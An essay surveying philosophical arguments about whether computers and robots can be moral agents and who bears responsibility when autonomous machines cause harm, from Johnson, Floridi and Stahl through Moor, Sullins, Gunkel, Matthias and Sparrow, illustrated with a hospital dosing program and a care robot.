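Johnson also thinks it is dangerous to call computers independent moral agents, because this separates what computers do from the people who made and deployed them. She fears it encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic, outside human control. People who believe this are less likely to try to improve a bad design.

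In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) raised this worry against Floridi and Sanders. They saw the dispute as a struggle over how to understand computers that behave independently, at a time when the term "artificial agent" had no settled meaning. They accepted that levels of abstraction are useful for some purposes, but for questions about agency and responsibility they wanted descriptions that keep computers connected to the people behind them.

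They also argued that a computer doesn't become a moral agent by doing a moral agent's job. As Tollon explains, they distinguished scientific models, which have to represent how something in the world works, from operational models, which only have to produce results. A program that trades shares can therefore be excellent even if it reasons nothing like a human trader. Similarly, a traffic light and a traffic officer both direct traffic, but they are not morally the same.

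This is a good objection to the case of H and W, which depends on two agents looking alike on film, but it is weaker against other theories that define agency by what a system does. An officer can wave an ambulance through, notice a child about to run into the road and explain afterwards why she held up a bus. The traffic light can't do any of this, so their jobs only partly overlap. A full account of the officer's job might include everything morally important about her without mentioning her inner life.

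The warning about language is harder to assess, because only evidence about how people react can show whether talk of machine agency makes them forget the designers. Even if it does, the claim that machines are agents could still be true, since true statements can have bad effects. If a machine someday acted for reasons of its own, calling it a tool would mislead people too. Johnson and Miller could reply that they are recommending a way of speaking, not describing what machines are. But then their recommendation doesn't support Johnson's "never", and people might have good reason to abandon it as machines change.

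Their argument that people have a choice is stronger. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes this argument about agents whose behaviour no human can fairly be held responsible for. If people release such agents, it will be because they decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility. A hospital could instead require a named doctor to answer for everything the dosing program does. The family would then know whom to ask about the overdose, whether or not the program was a moral agent.

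### Data without meaning

Bernd Carsten Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), based his argument on a common textbook definition of information as data with meaning. He argued that deciding what is right requires information about the situation, and that computers process only data because they do not grasp what the data mean. He denied that good results are enough for moral agency, since a working water tap would then be moral.

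In Stahl's main example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. We can't yet say whether this was wrong. A mad skater may have been racing towards her, she may have asked for the push, a passing bird may have startled the person who pushed her, or that person may have wanted a lorry to hit her. One could collect facts about the scene forever, and Stahl thought no algorithm could decide in advance which of them are relevant. He thought people can decide because they are part of the situation and know what such things mean in human life.

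The dosing program has a similar weakness. It receives a number for the woman's clotting time. If a nurse noticed another patient's name on the sample tube, she would know the number was useless. The program would treat it like any other reading unless somebody had also given it the labels. It also doesn't know that a life is at stake, and Floridi and Sanders's three criteria don't require it to.

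Stahl wanted to avoid a long dispute about what understanding is, so he used the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. In this test, an interrogator discusses morality with a human and a machine. If interrogators can't identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent.

Stahl doubted that a computer would pass any time soon. Wittgenstein had written that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and Stahl inferred that a machine could understand moral language only by taking part in moral discussion. But it would have to understand the language before it could take part. Human beings overcome this circularity by growing up among other people. Stahl suggested that a machine might have to do something similar, which would require a body, emotions and the ability to learn.

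Stahl limited his conclusion to the computers of his time and conceded that it would be difficult to show that computers will never understand meaning. This makes his claim more defensible than Johnson's, but also easier for new technology to overturn. Programs without a body or a childhood can now discuss the old lady at length and list facts that would change the verdict, which is a great deal of progress if the difficulty was picking out relevant facts. If the difficulty was understanding, one can still say that they merely produce suitable words. But then no conversation could have settled the matter, and the Moral Turing Test was the wrong test. Stahl partly admitted this when he wrote that if a computer passed the test, its moral status would need another debate.

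### Himma on deliberation and consciousness

Kenneth Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) describes two capacities that philosophers generally consider necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he then does.

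The other is knowledge of right and wrong. Himma divides it into four abilities, which together amount to a basic capacity for moral deliberation:

- to form and use moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- to grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it;
- to identify the facts that make a principle relevant;
- to apply principles correctly in clear cases, for example by recognising that it is wrong to set fire to someone.

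Himma's account is more precise than Johnson's appeal to freedom, and it fits ordinary practice. He counts a dog as an agent because it performs acts, but not as a moral agent. We also don't punish people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do.

His minimum condition for free choice is too weak by itself. The drugged man's own rage causes his blows, just as an ordinary man's anger does, so in that sense he directly causes them. But he has lost the ability to stop himself when he can see that he should. The dosing program also directly causes the pump to speed up. A better condition would require agents to be able to control their actions by their own judgement, so an agent would need some of the second capacity to have the first.

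Himma argues that both capacities require consciousness, although neither is defined in terms of it. His main reason is that moral agents must be accountable. He holds that praise, reward, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame, so censuring an unconscious machine would be irrational, however sophisticated the machine. For Himma, whether there can be artificial moral agents therefore depends on whether machines can be conscious.

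Floridi could accept everything Himma says about censure, because he doesn't think a moral agent has to be a fitting target of it. But Himma's argument has a gap even for those who disagree with Floridi. Censure can make people feel bad, but it can also show them that they did wrong and give them a reason to behave differently. A man who never feels shame but can understand a complaint, accept that it is justified and make amends would still have moral duties, and censuring him would have a point. He is conscious, but the censure seems to work through his understanding and not through any feeling. If an unconscious machine could understand a complaint in the same way, censuring it might have a point too, though punishing it probably wouldn't.

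Himma would do better to argue that moral understanding itself depends on experience. Perhaps someone who had never felt pain couldn't grasp why it is wrong to cause it. Later writers disagree about this kind of claim. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they lack sentience. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, Jen Semler argues that something unconscious could have moral concepts and moral understanding.

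Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, rejects the view that moral agency requires inner states, because of the problem of other minds. Nobody can directly observe another person's experiences, so if moral agency required them, we could never establish that anyone else was a moral agent. He therefore prefers a functionalist account, in which moral agency depends on what a system does.

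This argument has the same weakness as Floridi's complaint that we lack access to an agent's mind, since a condition can matter even when it is hard to check. We also have better evidence of minds in other people than in machines, because other people have bodies and brains like ours, share our ancestry and behave much as we do when they are hurt. It isn't arbitrary to trust this evidence and still doubt that a computer has a mind.

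Tollon's objection therefore counts against anyone who is certain that no machine could have the states Johnson and Himma require for moral agency, but it doesn't refute their view that those states are required. It is a bigger problem for Himma than for Johnson, because juries can infer an intention from behaviour, while a machine might behave the same way with or without experience. Even if Himma is right that consciousness is necessary, we may be unable to use his condition to decide the cases we most want to decide.

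### Could a computer have its own reasons?

In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) departed from his earlier work with Johnson. He still required a moral agent to act for its own reasons, but argued that a computer could do so. Johnson can't object that he leaves out intention, as she can with Floridi.

Powers defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. He takes his account of reasons from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who holds that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that a particular act is of that kind. For example, Smith embraces Jones because he wants to appear warm and believes that embracing Jones will make him appear so. Powers adds that the agent must intend the act.

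He then imagines a computer that kills Jones. Its internal states represent that Jones is standing at certain coordinates, that Jones is to be killed and that the computer is to use lethal force. If these states caused the killing through the normal operation of the software, Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent. We wouldn't be if an electrical surge had switched some circuits and set off the weapon. On Powers's account, neither the surge nor John's seizure is an action, because the right kind of internal state didn't cause what happened.

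One objection is that anybody who opened the computer would find circuits and no reasons. Powers replies that we don't find reasons among neurons either. A brain scan might help to explain why a man behaved strangely, but it would not show us his reasons, which we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and plans. Powers also assumes that human beings are entirely physical, and infers that moral agency requires nothing that a computer must lack in principle. On that assumption, Johnson's claim that computers can never be moral agents is very hard to defend. A defender would have to show that only living things can have reasons, which Johnson's five conditions don't do.

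It is harder to show that the reasons would be the computer's own. Powers distinguishes external intentional states from internal ones. Maps, sentences and well-designed shovels have the external kind, because people made them to represent or fit something. Internal states mean something to whatever has them. John Searle had argued that computers manipulate symbols by rules, and that the symbols have only the meanings people give them. Powers answers that he can think of no evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it. One could say the same of a pocket calculator. Like Johnson's "no way of knowing", his answer is a reason to leave the question open, but it doesn't support the view that any computer has reasons of its own.

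Powers also argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, because a book has meaningful contents but isn't conscious. By his own distinction, though, a book has only external intentionality, so the example doesn't show whether internal intentional states could exist without consciousness, and he hasn't refuted Himma on this point.

His theory is also stricter about simple machines than his definition suggests. Powers holds that an agent must represent moral patients for them to become part of its reasons, and he expects future computers to recognise them as separate beings whose status matters. The dosing program represented a clotting time and a dose, but not the woman as someone it could harm. One could give a reason explanation of a sort for its action, that it wanted her clotting time to be within a certain range and believed a higher dose would bring it there, but by Powers's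 standard it was not a moral agent. A machine that did represent her as someone it could harm, and changed the dose because of it, might be one.

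## 2006–2014: Degrees of moral agency, and attempts to replace the question

Floridi and Sanders thought that some programs were moral agents, and Johnson thought that none could be. Neither answer was much help to someone deciding how much moral judgement to build into a hospital robot. From 2006, several philosophers proposed that moral agency comes in kinds or degrees. Others thought the question itself was flawed and suggested different ones.

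### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in a 2006 article. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated them with examples:

1. Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the need for slave boys to ride the camels.
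2. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. A cash machine checks that customers have the money and often limits what they can withdraw in a day.
3. Explicit ethical agents can pick out the ethically relevant facts in varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor had only fictional examples, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting.
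4. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult human beings do.

Moor thought engineers should aim for the third kind. He imagined a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and suggested testing it by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers.

This approach lets people work on machine ethics without first settling what consciousness is. A chess program can play well without consciousness or free will, and Moor saw no reason why ethics should be different. He suggested that people need free will partly to resist temptation, and that engineers need not give a robot any temptations.

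The comparison with chess is convincing about the quality of decisions, but Moor wanted more than good decisions. He said explicit agents act from ethics, not merely according to it, which is Kant's distinction. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to protect his reputation acts according to duty, while one who does so because cheating is wrong acts from duty. But Moor also said an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles, and the first shopkeeper does that too.

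Another objection is that the weaker kinds are not agents. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* applies the scheme to cutlery, counting an ordinary knife as an ethical impact agent and the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal as an implicit one. Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that only full ethical agents are agents at all. One can accept this and still think that a machine might someday become a full ethical agent.

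Builders do need to distinguish a safety catch from a program that weighs principles, whatever they call the two, as Moor could reply, but that doesn't make his scheme a scale of agency. The camel jockeys count as agents because of their effects, and the cash machine because of its makers' precautions. In another of his examples, a program that misreads dates after 1999 becomes an unethical impact agent in 2000, although the program hasn't changed.

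### Wallach and Allen's levels

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen used two scales, a machine's autonomy (what it can do without people) and its sensitivity to morally relevant facts. According to Yale Scientific, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace.

At the lowest level, operational morality, designers and users have made all the moral decisions in advance, as with a gun that has a childproof catch. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* presents this level as an extension of ordinary safety engineering. A machine with functional morality can assess and respond to some morally relevant features of a situation. An autopilot has a little functional morality because it flies the plane on its own and avoids manoeuvres that would distress the passengers. A program that advises doctors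 on ethical dilemmas is more sensitive to moral considerations but has almost no autonomy. No machine had reached the top level, full moral agency.

On these two scales, the dosing program in the hospital case had a lot of autonomy, because it could change a patient's treatment overnight, but very little sensitivity, because it used little except test results. That combination was dangerous, and engineers could have made the program safer by reducing its autonomy or increasing its sensitivity.

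It is less clear what sensitivity to a moral fact is. The program responded to the woman's clotting time without grasping why it mattered, the difficulty Stahl had raised. Wallach and Allen conceded that words like "knowledge" may apply to such machines only metaphorically. Metaphorical knowledge is enough for engineering, but the concession weakens the idea of a continuum from hammers to people, because a machine could keep improving at metaphorical knowledge without ever acquiring the literal kind. Allen, in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), said that the word "artificial" is needed to remind us of our role in shaping these systems.

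It can also be hard to decide what to grade. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises the book's use of the 2003 power blackout in the United States, when control systems shut down power plants with almost no time for anyone to intervene. Judgements about responsibility are clearer for a single robot than for a network of that size.

### Sullins's three tests

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, built on Floridi and Sanders's theory but added conditions. A robot is a moral agent if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

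- Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it?
- Is its behaviour so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm?
- Can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone, as a nurse has to her patients?

Under Sullins's tests, a robot need only appear to have intentions and a sense of duty, and it need not be conscious or a person. The tests still exclude some things that Floridi and Sanders's criteria seem to include. Sullins says that bacteria, among other things, are autonomous, but that autonomy alone does not make them responsible moral agents.

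Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that no robot could be a moral agent. His laboratory's robot PERI could hold a globe, which stood for a good act, or drop it, which stood for a bad one. Its program determined which it did, and adding a random element would only have made the result random. Sullins replied, in a later version of his own paper, that people are also products of culture, education and brain chemistry, so this argument would exclude them too. The reply is fair, but PERI would still fail Sullins's second test, because its program explains everything it does without mentioning intentions.

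However, that test has the same problem as Floridi's criteria, because a family may need to mention a robot's intentions to explain its behavior, while its engineers need only mention its code. Sullins answers that we should ask his questions at a reasonable level of abstraction, and that a robot is a robust moral agent if it seems autonomous from many points of view. Using several points of view is better than choosing one, but the engineers' explanation is still better informed than the family's.

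Sullins also concludes that a robot has moral rights if it passes all three tests. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, similarly proposes that we can have obligations only to machines with at least Wallach and Allen's functional morality. But a robot could pass Sullins's tests without being able to suffer or want anything, and it is hard to see what its rights would protect. Floridi could answer that the robot has minimal worth, but his theory also gives minimal worth to a robot that fails every test.

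### A care robot under the three schemes

Suppose a care robot lives with an old man called Arthur. It stops moving if it touches him. It reminds him to take his heart tablets. If he refuses, it compares the risk of a missed dose with his wish to be left alone, using weights its engineers chose, and decides whether to call a nurse. The nurse can also operate it remotely.

| What the robot does | Moor's kinds | Wallach and Allen's levels | Sullins's tests |
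|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when it touches Arthur | Implicit | Operational | Passes only the first |
| Decides whether to call the nurse | Explicit, in a narrow area | Functional | Passes all three if nobody can explain the decision without intentions and duties |
| Moves under the nurse's control | Implicit, if its safety features still work | Operational | Fails the first |

Moor allows one machine to belong to several kinds, so he can accept all three rows at once. This fits Poulsen's (2019) recommendation that care robots be safe by design and make explicit ethical decisions only within predetermined limits. For Sullins, by contrast, the robot stops being a candidate for moral agency whenever the nurse takes over.

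The schemes differ most over what follows if the robot leaves Arthur alone one evening and he dies. Moor would call the robot causally responsible and repair it, and he says such robots would have no rights. Wallach and Allen would say it needed more sensitivity or less autonomy. Sullins would have to treat the robot as a moral agent that had failed in its duty to Arthur if it passed his tests. He would probably say it didn't pass, because he thought no robot caregiver yet did. He compares owners of less capable machines to owners of guard dogs, who deserve most of the praise or blame for what their dogs do.

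### How machines appear to us

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thought that philosophers should pay less attention to what machines really are and more to how they appear to us. We blame our neighbours without first checking that they have minds, and a court can't inspect a defendant's will, so it relies on how he appears and on a reconstruction of the crime. Coeckelbergh concluded that we are justified in treating a robot as a free and conscious agent to the extent that it appears to us as one. He called this virtual moral agency, and thought it could justify virtual responsibility and virtual blame.

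No robot of the time appeared this way to him. Until one did, he wanted people to blame users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible. He also considered whether people might punish a robot that could look unhappy. This would satisfy their sense of grievance without hurting anyone, but he suspected that it would make society less humane.

Coeckelbergh's approach describes everyday life well, including the way players blame a computer-controlled character in a game. It also avoids the problem of other minds. But it no longer distinguishes an agent from a good imitation of one. As he points out, designers can give a machine whatever appearance they like, so a company could make Arthur's robot seem more responsible by giving it a sad face. The dosing program, which killed someone, has no face and would hardly appear to be an agent.

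The comparison with courts also supports the opposite view, because jurors treat appearances as evidence of something else. If a new video showed that a convicted man had pulled the trigger during a seizure, they would say that their verdict had been wrong, even though he had appeared guilty at the time. Coeckelbergh replies that some perceptions and reconstructions are more adequate than others. If he means that they are closer to what happened, reality matters after all. If he means that they still seem right after longer acquaintance, he can explain how we correct a first impression, but a machine that kept up the right appearance forever would then be as responsible as a person, whatever was going on inside it.

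### Who decides what counts

David Gunkel went further in his book *The Machine Question* (2012), which he abridged in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2013). He argued that the categories of agent and patient are too unstable to settle the matter. Philosophers explain moral agency by personhood and personhood by consciousness, but they disagree about what consciousness is and can't detect it in anyone else. Starting with patients doesn't help, because suffering is just as hard to define and detect. Gunkel cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because our concept of pain is too confused to build from. Gunkel inferred that we can't be certain even that human beings are moral agents.

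This is too strict a requirement for a concept. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain isn't a heap. Similarly, disagreement about consciousness makes some machines hard to classify, but not cash machines.

Gunkel praises Floridi's information ethics for including more than any rival theory, but considers it one more "centrism". Human-centred, animal-centred and life-centred theories each grant moral consideration to whatever has a chosen feature, and Floridi does the same with existence. Gunkel objects that this values other beings only for what they have in common and ignores their differences. He also objects that somebody has to choose the feature. The environmental philosopher Thomas Birch called any such criterion an act of power over others, and Gunkel thinks this applies even to a criterion that everything meets.

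Floridi can answer the complaint about difference, because his theory gives all things the same minimum worth and allows them to differ above it. The complaint about power is a useful warning, since the people who drew earlier boundaries usually placed themselves inside, but it doesn't show that a criterion is wrong. Gunkel takes his title from Mary Wollstonecraft, who argued that women have reason and that men were wrong to treat them as if they didn't. She needed a criterion to show that excluding women was a mistake.

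Gunkel looks for an alternative in Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that an encounter with another's face makes a demand on us before we have classified anyone as agent or patient. But Levinas meant human faces, and Matthew Calarco, who extends the idea as far as insects and dirt, doesn't mention machines. Gunkel therefore ends without answering yes or no and calls for rethinking how we decide moral standing. He suggests that we may confer standing in our relationships with others, and that "relativism" need not be a term of abuse. This may describe well how people come to care about a robot, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital would be mistaken to care about the dosing program.

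### Torrance's realism

In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) replied to both Coeckelbergh and Gunkel that such mistakes are possible. He imagined a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it for mowing the lawn badly. Torrance held that there is a fact about whether the robot is suffering, and that whether the owner wrongs it depends largely on this fact. Society could be wrong about both. People might give resources that humans needed to huge numbers of unfeeling machines they believed were suffering, or they might inflict real suffering on a huge scale because they failed to notice it.

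Torrance compared the question to whether there is life on a distant planet. Scientists may disagree about what would prove it, but their agreement wouldn't determine whether life exists there. He answered the problem of other minds by arguing that if two people were physically alike in all relevant respects and only one had experiences, the difference would be either supernatural or inexplicable. He concluded that experience must depend on natural features that we can look for.

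A critic can object that a fact is no help if nobody can establish it. Torrance responded with a draft list of eleven conditions to test for, including a brain-like structure, a metabolism, a childhood of some kind, fluent social behaviour and success in tests like Turing's. He admitted that researchers would disagree about which matter most. Arthur's robot might meet the social condition and fail the one about metabolism, and researchers couldn't tell from the list what to conclude. But the list still gives them something to investigate, which an appeal to social consensus doesn't.

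Torrance was writing mainly about moral patients, and his view is strongest there. He adds in a note that we can also be wrong about agency, either by blaming machines for what their designers did or by denying machines credit they deserve. But, as with MENACE, the matchbox machine, someone who knew every property of a machine would still have to decide whether it was an agent, because examining the machine would not show which properties agency requires.

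### Moral factors

*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) kept the standard concept of a moral agent and introduced another concept for machines. Brey was responding mainly to philosophers who called even simple artefacts agents. The sociologist Bruno Latour had argued that a speed bump enforces a moral rule much as a police officer does. Powers and Johnson had also called artefacts moral agents in a 2004 paper, before Johnson settled on "moral entities".

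Brey thinks we should judge concepts by their usefulness, as Behdadi and Munthe later did when they proposed replacing the debate about artificial moral agency with more practical questions. By that standard, he finds that calling a speed bump an agent helps us see that artefacts affect how people behave, but obscures the fact that we can reason with a police officer, whereas we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump.

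He therefore calls anything that helps determine a moral outcome, or someone's moral behaviour, a "moral factor". A factor is positive or negative depending on whether it supports or undermines a given moral principle. It is intentional or accidental depending on whether anyone meant it to have that effect. For safe driving, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor, a pothole that slows cars down is a positive accidental one, and oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is a negative intentional one.

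In the hospital case, the dosing program, the rule that let it act without a doctor's approval, and perhaps the lack of an alarm were negative accidental factors in the woman's death. Brey calls the study of such arrangements structural ethics, and its main purpose is to redesign them. This approach gives the hospital most of what Floridi hoped to gain from calling the program accountable, without suggesting that the program did wrong.

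An obvious objection to the term "moral factor" is that it covers almost anything, including the weather. Brey can accept this because he doesn't use the term to single out machines, and he leaves judgements about persons to what he calls individual ethics. But the term doesn't help explain how a program that revises its own rules differs from the weather.

Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for the most advanced machines, which could deliberate about moral questions, explain their decisions and accept criticism of them, but would lack free will and the capacity to feel blame. He also thinks machines can easily satisfy one condition of moral agency, that others expect them to behave morally, because we already expect artefacts not to be designed to produce unethical results. But that is an expectation about designers. A hospital expects a pump's manufacturer to have been careful,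 but it only expects the pump itself to work.

Brey assigns responsibility only to humans, and he hopes that a full account of the factors will show how to divide it among them. This should work when someone ignored a warning or skipped a test. But if everyone involved in the woman's treatment had taken reasonable care, the hospital could list every factor in her death and still find nobody to blame.

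## Since 2004: Who is responsible when an autonomous machine does harm

If everyone involved in the overdose took reasonable care, the woman's family have nobody to blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. The term dates from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argued that machines that learn would make such cases common.

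### The argument from control

Matthias begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manual passes control of a machine from its maker to its operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. If a man burns his house down with a candle, it is his fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the maker's. Occasionally nobody is at fault. A technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars waits 20 minutes for each radio signal to arrive, and if the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss.

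Matthias then imagines that the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose a route. If it drives into a hole now, the operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle recorded on Mars. The general argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and had the relevant knowledge.
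2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias supports the second step by describing how such machines work. A programmer can read an ordinary program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results, so it has to make mistakes to improve. His example is a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but this doesn't rule out long waits while the lift is still learning.

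The weakest part of the argument is the step from an unpredictable event to an unpredictable danger. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't know which child will find it, but he is still to blame. The engineers in the hospital case couldn't have predicted this overdose, but they could have predicted that a program that revises its own rules might someday give an overdose, and they could have set a maximum dose. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but the woman's family would probably want to pursue it.

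This objection does not rule out every case. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If a healthy man spends a terrible month believing he is dying, everyone may have acted well, because the alternative was no diagnosis at all.

It isn't obvious that this is worse than the sandstorm on Mars, but a definition Johannes Himmelreich proposed in 2019 explains the difference. He says a responsibility gap occurs when something that is only a minimal agent does an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same would have been. It therefore matters whether a mindless program can be an agent. If the dosing program is not an agent at all, the overdose was an accident. If it is a minimal agent, there may be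 a gap, but only if a doctor would have been to blame for choosing the same dose. She wouldn't have been if the dose was reasonable given the test results.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished responsibility gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility roughly means people's readiness to recognise and fulfil their duties before harm occurs. So people may still have duties to explain the harm and prevent another even when nobody is culpable, as Floridi's complaint about the juridical fallacy implies.

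### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that correctly identifies enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or was avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

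Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007 but thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer once a machine really chooses its own targets. The machine itself is responsible only if people can punish it. Docking its wages or destroying it would be punishment only if it suffered in such a way that people would owe it something if it proved innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

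Sparrow adds the principle that in a just war, someone must be responsible for each death. He considers this the least we owe our enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop this requirement as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies learn to jam communications.

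Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier to explain how it could be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible, yet not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. The comparison seems to work against him. A commander who arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a village is to blame for the people they kill, and he is more guilty because children can't be trusted to judge whom to shoot. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending them and that nobody is guilty of the decision to shoot a particular farmer. But the farmer's relatives would know whom to accuse and what he did wrong. The same would be true of an officer who released the aircraft knowing that it might kill prisoners.

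Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept this "blank check" responsibility in advance. A general who signs can't easily complain that the arrangement is unfair, and he has a strong reason to keep a dangerous machine out of service. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, she does not become guilty of his crime. The general's signature can settle who must resign or explain himself to the victims' relatives, and if he signed carelessly, he is at fault for doing so.

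### Two separate decisions

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) argued against Matthias and Sparrow by building on her earlier point that people choose whether to release such machines. She argued that people who decide to build and use a machine that nobody can understand or control can still hold someone responsible for what it does, because holding nobody responsible is a separate decision.

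She supports this by treating accountability, in the ordinary sense of having to answer to others, as a relationship that people create through laws, job descriptions and professional codes. Under some of these, people already have to answer for things they couldn't control. Under strict liability, for instance, a company may have to pay for the harm its product causes even if it took every precaution. Johnson sees a good reason to keep people responsible for machines too, because it puts pressure on developers to make the machines safe.

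Johnson is right that a society never has to leave a machine's victims with no one to hold responsible. Even if, as Matthias wrote, doing without learning machines is not a realistic option, a country could still require their owners to pay for the harm. He explicitly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which made the responsibility gap look wider than it is, since a legislature can close the legal part with a statute.

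The law can't close the moral part of the responsibility gap so easily. It could make the hospital's chief pharmacist answerable for everything the dosing program does, but if she had no say in buying the program and no power to switch it off, blaming her for the overdose would be unfair. Matthias worried about justice to people in her position, and an arrangement can be unjust to them even though people chose it. Johnson draws attention to the people who made that choice, who often have more to answer for than the person nearest the machine.

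### Harmless actions that add up

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) described cases in which many actions that are morally neutral, or nearly so, together have a good or bad effect. The agents may be people, machines or a mixture of the two. One of his examples is a British bank that gave charities 25p for every £100 customers spent on its credit cards. No single purchase made much difference, but between 1994 and 2007 the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million for the charity. He thinks most actions fall below a threshold of moral importance but can cross it when they combine.

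The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose that a patient should get 1,000 units of a blood thinner an hour, and that anything above 1,100 is dangerous. A laboratory machine misreads her blood slightly, which raises the dose by 3 per cent. A nurse's estimate of her weight raises it by another 3 per cent, the dosing program's latest revision by 3 per cent, and a pump that runs a little fast by 3 per cent. The hospital tolerates errors of up to 5 per cent in each. The patient gets

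1,000 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 1,126 units,

which is too much. If any one of the four errors had been absent, she would have received about 1,093 units and been safe. Each error was acceptable by itself, and each was necessary for the harm.

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, explains why ordinary ethics has trouble with this. Alice may mean to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together may cause a third thing that neither meant. If we blame people only for what they intend, nobody is to blame for it. He therefore proposes to start from the harm and work backwards:

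1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible, unless there is a reason to make an exception.
4. Change what the agents do.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

No one has to prove that any of the agents was careless or meant harm. In the example, the nurse, the laboratory, the makers of the program and the makers of the pump would all have a reason to improve. If each cut its error from 3 to 2 per cent, the patient would get about 1,082 units. Floridi thinks that if everyone knows the rule in advance, and knows that everyone else knows it, they may prevent the harm entirely.

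Floridi models this on strict liability and on backpropagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. The comparison with backpropagation is loose, because backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, whereas Floridi's default gives every agent full responsibility. Suppose the program had raised the dose by 9 per cent and the other three errors had raised it by 1 per cent each. The patient would get about 1,123 units, almost the same as before. Removing one of the small errors would still leave her with about 1,112, so only the program's error would be necessary to make the dose dangerous. Floridi's default would still make all four agents fully responsible.

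He allows exceptions, and two Dutch cases show how they might work. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily put things right. On a certain river, ships could moor three abreast. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth crew was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. On this reasoning, a nurse who could have weighed the patient would be fully responsible, like the cyclists, while a nurse with no scales and no time would not be responsible, like the crews of the first three ships.

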